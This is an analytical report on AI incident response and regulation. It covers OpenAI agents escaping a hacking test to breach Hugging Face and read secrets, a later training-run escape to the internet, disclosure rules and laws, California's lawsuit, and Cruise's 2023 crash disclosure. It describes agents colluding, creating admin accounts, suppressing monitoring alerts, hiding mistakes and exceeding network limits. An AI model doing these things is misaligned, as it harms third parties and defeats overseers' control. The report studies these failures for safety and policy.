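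During the five and a half hours, the agents read 956 keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems and took control of a machine in its research network.

### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' behaviour during many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not switched the software on for this test. It had also removed the filters that customers' models have, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

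OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so they are part of its deployment gate. In this case, the testing itself caused the kind of harm that the gate is supposed to prevent. In a test that OpenAI built after the breach, models with its ordinary product settings were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. That is reassuring for customers, but it also means that a model may be more dangerous during testing than after release, so a developer needs a separate gate before running the test.

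Conventional security software raised alerts. On 27 June responders traced one to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. When the tests resumed two days later, the agents soon found another way out.

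Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these warnings or failed to act on them. The leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message exchange, or did not grasp its importance, although another team had seen some of it in May. Responders repaired the service as they would after an ordinary intrusion, but the models that had broken into it still had the same tendencies. Behaviour monitoring would have produced an earlier alert, but staff could have dismissed it, as those on call dismissed an alert in June.

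OpenAI could also have found one of the causes in its own test results. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the unauthorised exchange. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems broken. It could also limit the time an agent may spend on a previously unsolved task, which would cost less than the training and would not depend on the training working.

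### Containment and the first pause

On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked the hacking test throughout the company. Shutting down the main model involved took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with this family of models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the weights, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had discovered since then. An up-to-date list of where each model was running, which a company can prepare before any incident, would have saved them that search.

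OpenAI also paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It resumed this work in stages, soon restoring a more limited way of running code, then reviewing each kind of work separately and moving safety research to the new, more secure environments first.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its technical report. OpenAI paused the training because of both the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking, so the length of the pause doesn't show how serious it thought the breach was.

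On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of how the models had behaved. OpenAI's own report describes the missed warnings candidly and gives a good account of what happened, but it is weaker as a plan. In it, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, without giving owners or deadlines for the unfinished changes. OpenAI's review of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users had the same gap a year earlier.

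### What OpenAI's replay can show

OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also reports that, in a replay of the incident, an alert came about 30 minutes after the first escape. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own tests, and nobody has published an independent check of either.

A replay is a sensible first test, because a monitor that misses a known incident is unlikely to catch the next one. Passing is weaker evidence than failing. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to make the monitor used in its investigation better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the monitor in daily use has the same improvements, the replay tests it on the incident that informed them.

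The alert time also means little without a false positive rate. If OpenAI ran 1 million monitored runs a week, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would call staff about 1,000 times a week, or once every ten minutes. Such a monitor could do very well in the replay and still be useless in practice. A proper test would require outsiders to plant new kinds of misbehaviour among ordinary runs and count both the misses and the false alarms.

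### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours more.

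OpenAI reported that an automatic control should have ended the run but did not, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) explains, and that staff then stopped it by hand. The control's failure left people confused about whether the run should have stopped at all. Headlines, including the one on TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), said that OpenAI's "kill switch" had failed. That could suggest that staff tried to turn the model off and couldn't, or that the model resisted, but OpenAI reported neither.

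The confusion is more worrying because a reviewer who expects software to stop a dangerous run may conclude, when the run continues, that it is not dangerous. An unreliable automatic stop can then be worse than none, because without one the reviewer would know that the decision was hers. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts should have resolved that confusion. If this alert was in that class, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

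| Measure | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From outside access to the alert | 11.5 days | 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the first stop | About 5.5 hours | About 2.5 hours |
| From the alert to public disclosure | 2 days | Less than a week |
| Known effect outside OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face and misuse of accounts at other services | Questions sent to a chatbot |

Detection was about 1,100 times faster in September than in July, but stopping the activity was only about twice as fast, even though staff had only one training run to deal with.

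OpenAI had approved the run based on a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access. Having the safety case in writing let OpenAI see which assumption had failed, which is a good reason to write safety cases down. The safety case apparently did not cover what would happen between an alert and the run being stopped.

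OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences again. The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty makes a behaviour rarer, but a rare behaviour will still occur over millions of attempts.

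### A faster switch

After the September incident, OpenAI restricted web requests to approved sites and added two layers of network blocking, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The second layer adds little protection if both can fail for the same reason.

The July breach also showed that responders needed a quick way to halt every run of a given kind. In August OpenAI was developing tools to do this by type of work, agent or test. It now has a central stop system that it says can halt a model within 35 seconds. If the stop system breaks down, it blocks all requests, which engineers call failing closed.

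Failing closed means that the service goes down whenever the stop system does. If the stop system is unavailable 0.1% of the time, those outages alone use up the whole error budget of a service with a 99.9% target. Engineers who lose work this way may look for ways around the stop system, so it has to be more reliable than what it controls. Failing closed also protects only against a breakdown of the stop system, and the model keeps running if the system works but nobody orders a stop.

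Deciding whether to stop a run now takes people far longer than stopping it. With September's alert time, a reviewer who decided immediately could have ended the run about 19 minutes after the agent got out, and one who used the full 30 minutes allowed would have ended it after about 46. Cutting the switch's time from 35 seconds to 5 would hardly change either figure.

On 11 July, the agents were sharing working credentials for Hugging Face's live systems 26 minutes after they first extracted data from one of its servers. At that speed, 30 minutes is too long to spend deciding whether an alert is real. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be safer, if the cost of false alarms is bearable. Suppose a needless pause wastes $50,000 of computing time, and an immediate pause prevents a breach that would cost $10 million. Pausing immediately is then worthwhile if more than about one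 in 200 severe alerts is real. OpenAI says it eventually aims to have software shut down the most serious cases without waiting for a person. What happened in September is a reason to test such a shutdown often, by setting off harmless alerts and checking that the runs stop.

OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training. Depending on severity, staff would contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next one. Such thresholds could have helped before July, since a rising rate of misbehaviour is a useful signal even when each instance looks minor. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on.

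### The disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for reporting misalignment, which it defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then investigate and assign it to one of three tracks described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

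| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving other organisations | No fixed date |

Each published report is to cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI does not have to publish every odd output, and technical staff decide which cases qualify. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, add that overruled employees can take a case to senior leaders. The company can publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, although legal or security obligations may delay the details.

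The procedure followed criticism of a case that OpenAI had not disclosed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the case for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had considered the case a research finding, whereas the breach had security consequences for another company. That distinction is real, but it means outsiders must rely on how OpenAI classifies an event. The right to appeal to senior leaders would not have helped here if, as Reuters reported, those leaders were keeping the case secret.

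OpenAI published six older cases along with the framework. They included models hiding mistakes, searching for other people's credentials and uploading files to public websites without permission. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour observed in the previous six months, although Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. Either OpenAI noticed that one months late or its description is imprecise. Either way, a target of six or twelve business days would have been a great improvement, if counted from when staff first see the behaviour. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often such behaviour happens, so readers can't use them to tell whether its models are getting better.

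The framework's weakness is that it sets fixed targets only for the simpler cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach, the most serious incident it has disclosed, would have gone on the slowest track, which has no deadline. Withholding technical details while another company repairs its systems is reasonable, but the same reason doesn't apply to a short notice that an incident has occurred. In July OpenAI published such a notice the day after it made the connection, so a two-day target would be realistic.

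The framework's first new test went fairly well. The September incident became public within five business days, even though it was embarrassing and came only four days after the announcement. But the targets are voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has left out any incidents.

### Anthropic's halt and restart

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. It halted its external cyber evaluations and later restarted them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, so slow detection and disclosure were not unique to OpenAI.

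Halting the tests removed the immediate danger, but it also cut off evidence that a developer needs at its release gate. A company that stops measuring hacking ability while it keeps training and releasing models knows less about them when it has more reason to worry. A halt in testing is therefore safest when the releases that depend on those tests are delayed too. OpenAI faced this problem in August, when it needed new evidence about Astra after blocking its hacking test in July, but it had also delayed parts of Astra's development.

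Anthropic halted only the kind of test that had gone wrong, while OpenAI's September pause covered nearly all work with its most capable models, after an incident with much less serious consequences. A narrow halt disrupts less work and is enough if the fault lies in one test's settings. OpenAI had more reason for a broad pause because its second incident occurred in ordinary training on a search task, which suggested that the weakness was not confined to hacking tests.

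### A working response or a failing gate

The change in detection time is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's response was improving. OpenAI also accepted delays to its most important research twice in two months, and the second pause was broader than the first although the incident was smaller. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have closed the September gap without stopping everything else.

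Each time OpenAI resumed work after an incident, it was making a gate decision, and two of those decisions turned out badly, which suggests that the gate was failing. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July after blocking the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents escaped again within about a day. It restarted training after the August pause with much stronger security, but another agent escaped on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient.

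Fried and Sabin note that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a number of these incidents. If the experts are right, OpenAI's gates let through risks that other industries already know how to manage. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was a combination of models improving faster than the company expected and a lack of sufficient controls. The 27 June alert is a reason not to rely too much on the first explanation. Staff didn't need to foresee a new ability that day, because the software had just alerted them to agents doing something they were not supposed to do.

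The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's response was improving, but its gate was still too weak. In September the response was enough because the agent only asked a chatbot some questions, but July's agents could have done far more damage in the same two and a half hours. OpenAI should therefore not treat September's small harm as proof that its controls are adequate, and before a restart it should demand more than proof that it has closed the most recent gap. After July, it could reasonably have required human or AI attackers to spend a fixed time trying to get out by any route, and a planted alert to stop a real run within minutes. OpenAI's September condition, further attacks on its own defences, covers the first requirement. A planted alert would have exposed the faulty automatic stop before an agent did.

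## Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the European Union

OpenAI sets its own targets for disclosing incidents and can miss them without a legal penalty. California, New York and the European Union set fixed deadlines for reporting incidents to a public authority, but the authority does not have to publish the reports. Many of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed would probably not have to be reported under these rules.

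### Who must report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

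- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophe occurs, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

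Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the act its present form, repeats California's four definitions almost word for word. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

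The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines, in days, for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI as a signatory.

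Article 73 of the AI Act covers a different group, providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education or policing. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the reporting duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses like these, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

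| Rule | Incident | Report goes to | Deadline | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the developer determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
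| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the danger |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days | When the company learns that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days | The same |
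| EU Code | Death | The same | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The same | 15 days | The same |
| Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | When the provider or, in some cases, the system's user learns of the incident |

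The European rules require companies to report much less severe harm than the American rules do. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice and the patient dies. Under the Code, the company would have ten days to report the death after learning of its model's part in it. In California the same death would probably not be reportable, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and the harm is far from catastrophic.

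The Code allows more time to report a death than an infrastructure failure, presumably because a quick warning can still limit a failure that is spreading.

### When the clock starts

None of these deadlines is counted from the moment of the incident, and one that was would often be impossible to meet. For example, a five-day deadline counted from the end of the Hugging Face attack would have passed on 18 July 2026, two days before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. Under the Code, the five days would have started no later than 20 July.

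A drawback of counting a reporting deadline from discovery is that a company that monitors little may discover incidents late, and so report them late. Suppose two developers each have an incident on 1 March that SB 53 requires them to report within 15 days of discovery. The first developer's monitoring detects it that day, so its report is due by 16 March. The second doesn't monitor that kind of work and learns of the incident from a victim on 10 May, so its report is due by 25 May. If each reports on its last day, both meet the deadline, but the second report arrives 70 days after the first.

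Weak monitoring also makes a developer look safer. If two companies have the same number of incidents, but one detects 90% of them and the other detects 30%, the first will report three times as many.

New York's wording partly addresses this problem, because the 72 hours can also start once a company has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief. The company therefore can't postpone its report indefinitely by declining to reach a conclusion. In May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw a problem that senior staff missed. If the incident were reportable, New York could argue that the company learned the facts when that team did. But the rule still depends on someone at the company learning them.

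The Code goes further by requiring signatories to look for incidents, not just promptly report those they hear about. They must check sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

### The files on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

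SB 53 was in force and does not exclude incidents abroad, but the event may not have been severe enough to qualify. Opening files does not amount to a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss, so the event could have qualified only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Entering a system without permission does not establish either condition. If the event did qualify, OpenAI missed the 15-day deadline unless it learned of the event on or after 26 August.

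The RAISE Act was not yet in force. From January 2027, it could cover a similar event even if the victim were Australian, because coverage depends on whether the model has a connection with New York. A model that OpenAI offers to New Yorkers would have one, but an unreleased model that runs only on computers elsewhere might not. The act would still exclude most such events because it defines an incident the same way California does.

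The EU Code is the most likely of the four to have covered the event. It applies throughout a model's life, including development before release, and its section on incidents sets no requirement for where the harm must occur. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it and would have been late whichever day in August it found out. However, the Code does not define a "serious" breach, and it takes its definition of a "serious incident" from the AI Act. That definition covers death, harm to health, property or the environment, infrastructure failures and breaches of fundamental rights law. Security breaches are not listed, so OpenAI could argue that opening the files was reportable only if it also caused one of those harms.

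Article 73 would not have applied to this incident. Its duties had not yet taken effect, and a general-purpose agent is not automatically a high-risk system. It also requires reports to the authorities of the EU country where the incident happened, and this one happened in Australia.

None of the four rules clearly required a report of this event, and none would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about it. They direct reports to the regulator and set no deadline for telling the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. California may pass a report to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. A lower reporting category for unauthorised access, with a duty to tell the system's owner, would fit such cases better than a shorter deadline for catastrophes. Data-breach and computer crime laws may impose separate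 duties.

### Legal force for companies' own gates

These laws also affect release decisions. California and New York require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews both before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. It must also explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents. A company that promises to monitor its agents and then doesn't could therefore break the law even if it never discovers an incident to report.

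California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to report an incident or ignoring its own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about an important model. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might matter more.

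The company writes the rules it has to follow, and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 allows changes like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it replaced its unconditional promise to pause. The laws may even encourage vague frameworks, because developers who fear fines have a reason to make promises that are hard to enforce. A regulator can check a promise not to release a model that scores above 2.8 in a planning trial, but will struggle to prove that a company failed to make a "strong argument".

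Regulators can enforce precise promises. For example, if OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, California could ask whether the company broke its promise to halt development of a Critical model by continuing some work on GPT-6 Astra in August.

The EU Code connects incidents to gates more directly. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and fully assess a model before putting it on the market. If the risk is too high, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. They must also review their framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risk is unacceptable. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework, so it can check more than the public can.

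Neither California's law nor New York's requires an outside audit, although a company's framework must describe how it uses outside assessors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It seems to have had some effect, since ITPro reports that OpenAI has said its November agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord.

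### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Eight other states had sued the company in October over harm to ChatGPT users, but this was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it did so. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI chose to test its models. He calls the attack one of at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) adds that the alleged targets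 include government databases with sensitive health information. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The claims rest on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers or disrupts the community. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim that OpenAI missed an SB 53 deadline. The absence of such a claim would fit the law's high threshold, since the Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths and no reported loss near $1 billion. Bonta has asked the court to order safer development and testing and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes, remedies that could cost the company far more than an SB 53 fine.

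OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, but that does not rebut the claim that OpenAI, which had several warnings in the weeks before the attack, could have foreseen it. Whether those warnings make the attack a public nuisance is a separate legal question.

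The case is at an early stage. When Bonta filed it, no court had tested any of the allegations.

The figure of 80 incidents does not show how serious most of them were, and a company that searched its records less thoroughly might have found fewer.

### Fast reports and accurate ones

New York gives developers a fifth of the time California does to report an incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary, describes this as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. An early report lets others protect themselves, for instance by replacing stolen passwords. But it may also be wrong, like the Replit agent's claim that the data was lost, or incomplete, like Hugging Face's first announcement of the July attack.

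A hypothetical example shows when immediate reporting is worth the false alarms. Suppose a developer has 100 suspected incidents a year, 10 of them real, and needs two weeks to determine whether each one is real. Reporting every suspicion at once produces 90 needless reports, which cost $1.8 million if each takes $20,000 of staff time. Waiting delays the 10 real reports by a combined 140 days. Immediate reporting is therefore cheaper if each day of delay causes more than about $13,000 of avoidable harm, and a break-in at another company could easily cause more than that.

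That calculation assumes someone acts on the reports. If a state office only files them for an annual summary, a report after 72 hours prevents no more harm than one after 15 days. California and New York both let their offices pass reports on, so the benefit of New York's shorter deadline will depend on how quickly its office does so.

The Code reduces the conflict by splitting the report into stages. The company's first report covers, to the best of its knowledge, the dates, the harm, the model, the known chain of events and the company's response, and states what the company doesn't yet know. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. California and New York let developers amend their reports but don't require them to, so a developer might never correct an early mistake,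 although New York's office can ask for more information after an incident.

### Records that become evidence

If a safety engineer writes "this could happen again" to warn her colleagues after a near miss, a future plaintiff may use the note as evidence. The California lawsuit shows that this worry is realistic. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research the company published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Other developers may conclude that they should investigate less or write less down.

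The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, compares this with the EU's data protection rules, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. However, it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, the facts in a report can still help to prove a case. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but it does not give developers immunity from lawsuits.

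Keeping few records is also risky, because without logs a company can't show that it responded promptly or that an incident was smaller than a plaintiff claims. Bonta treats missing information as a reason for suspicion, arguing in his complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. Staff who know about a danger may also report it themselves, and SB 53 protects those who do so if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents.

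Liability is therefore more likely to discourage optional records, such as candid notes on near misses, than the basic logs a company needs for its own defence. The Code warns that companies may lose information about an incident before they learn of it, so it commits signatories to collecting that information beforehand and keeping incident documentation for at least five years. Legislators could also bar courts from treating a prompt report as proof of fault, while still letting plaintiffs use the underlying logs. Developers would then gain little by staying silent, and victims could still hold them responsible for what their agents did.

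## Permits for driverless cars: Cruise and Waymo

California's SB 53 lets AI developers decide for themselves when a model is ready for release. Companies need permits to run driverless taxis there, however, and the state can refuse or withdraw them. Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), obtained all the required permits but lost the two for driverless operation in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street.

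### Three steps to a driverless taxi

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues its permits in sequence. A company must test its cars first with a safety driver who can take over, and then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply to run a commercial service. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates passenger service.

Under rules approved in April 2026, light vehicles must complete at least 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases and heavy ones at least 500,000, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, adds that companies need a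 modified permit before they make certain changes. The retailer in the first section had no such rule, so a prompt edit bypassed its deployment gate.

Testing for only the required mileage can easily miss a rare fault. A fault that occurs once every 5 million miles would have only a 2% chance of appearing in 100,000 miles of testing.

The state therefore also needs powers over cars already in service. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, and under the 2026 rules it can instead limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. They must also report system failures, stranded cars and hard braking.

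The emergency rules address an old complaint that driverless cars obstruct emergency crews. In 2023 the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion in San Francisco. A filing published by SFCTA (2023), the county's transportation authority, objected that driverless cars had already obstructed crews more than 50 times, including by driving over fire hoses. It argued that the CPUC had applied only its minimum requirements, without asking whether they were sufficient. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the city had asked for safety requirements before any expansion. An outside licensor can therefore be lenient too. After a Cruise taxi was involved in an incident with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

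### The federal duty to report crashes

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The requirement applies if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused injury or property damage. In 2023, a company had to report within a day, update the report after 10 and 30 days, and describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

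NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed these deadlines, effective 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to make the first report. The separate ten-day report is no longer required, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

Readers can't compare companies simply by adding up these reports. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, so some of its totals exceed the real number of crashes. Companies also don't have to report near misses. In October 2023, NHTSA began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

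### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise commissioned investigations of the crash from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published both in a filing to the CPUC (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 p.m. in central San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision either.

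The driving fault came after the impact, when the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. Its collision software had wrongly placed the impact on the side of the car because the sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from detecting this. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

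The car stopped when a separate check found one rear wheel turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction requiring an immediate stop. By then the car had been moving again for about seven seconds, which left a remote operator hardly any time to understand the situation and intervene. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said that the cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over, so the wheel check may have prevented a much longer dragging. The check worked because it used different evidence from the software that had misjudged the collision.

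Cruise said this was its first injury to a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles. One event is too little data to establish a precise rate. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one injury in about 900,000 miles to one in nearly 200 million.

The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it, given the cars' overall record, and Cruise kept its driverless service running for three more weeks. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He was probably right that the same sequence would seldom recur, but 950 vehicles needed the same repair, and the fault had horrific results when it did appear. Cruise could also have set a simple condition for restarting, namely a fix that made the cars stay put after such an impact.

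### What Cruise told the regulators

An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. In notes from preparation for a meeting with NHTSA, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "Biggest issue candidly".

Cruise nevertheless decided to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and to wait for questions.

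| Body | What happened on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Mayor's Office | Cruise played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | It did not ask for more information |
| NHTSA | The video kept failing, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | The same afternoon |
| DMV | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about which video it played | 13 October |
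| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials discussed the dragging with Cruise | They saw it at the meeting |
| CPUC | A Cruise employee described the crash by telephone without mentioning the dragging | 19 October |

In its order suspending Cruise's testing permit, California DMV (2023) said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting believed that they had shown the full video, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that a poor connection hid the dragging. The CPUC has a similar dispute with Cruise. In a sworn statement published by CPUC (2023), its analyst said that a Cruise employee neither showed nor offered her any video. The employee recalled that he had offered and she had declined.

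These disputes matter less than they seem to, because the quality of the video would have been irrelevant if Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging in a single sentence. According to second-hand accounts, at least one employee was relieved afterwards that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

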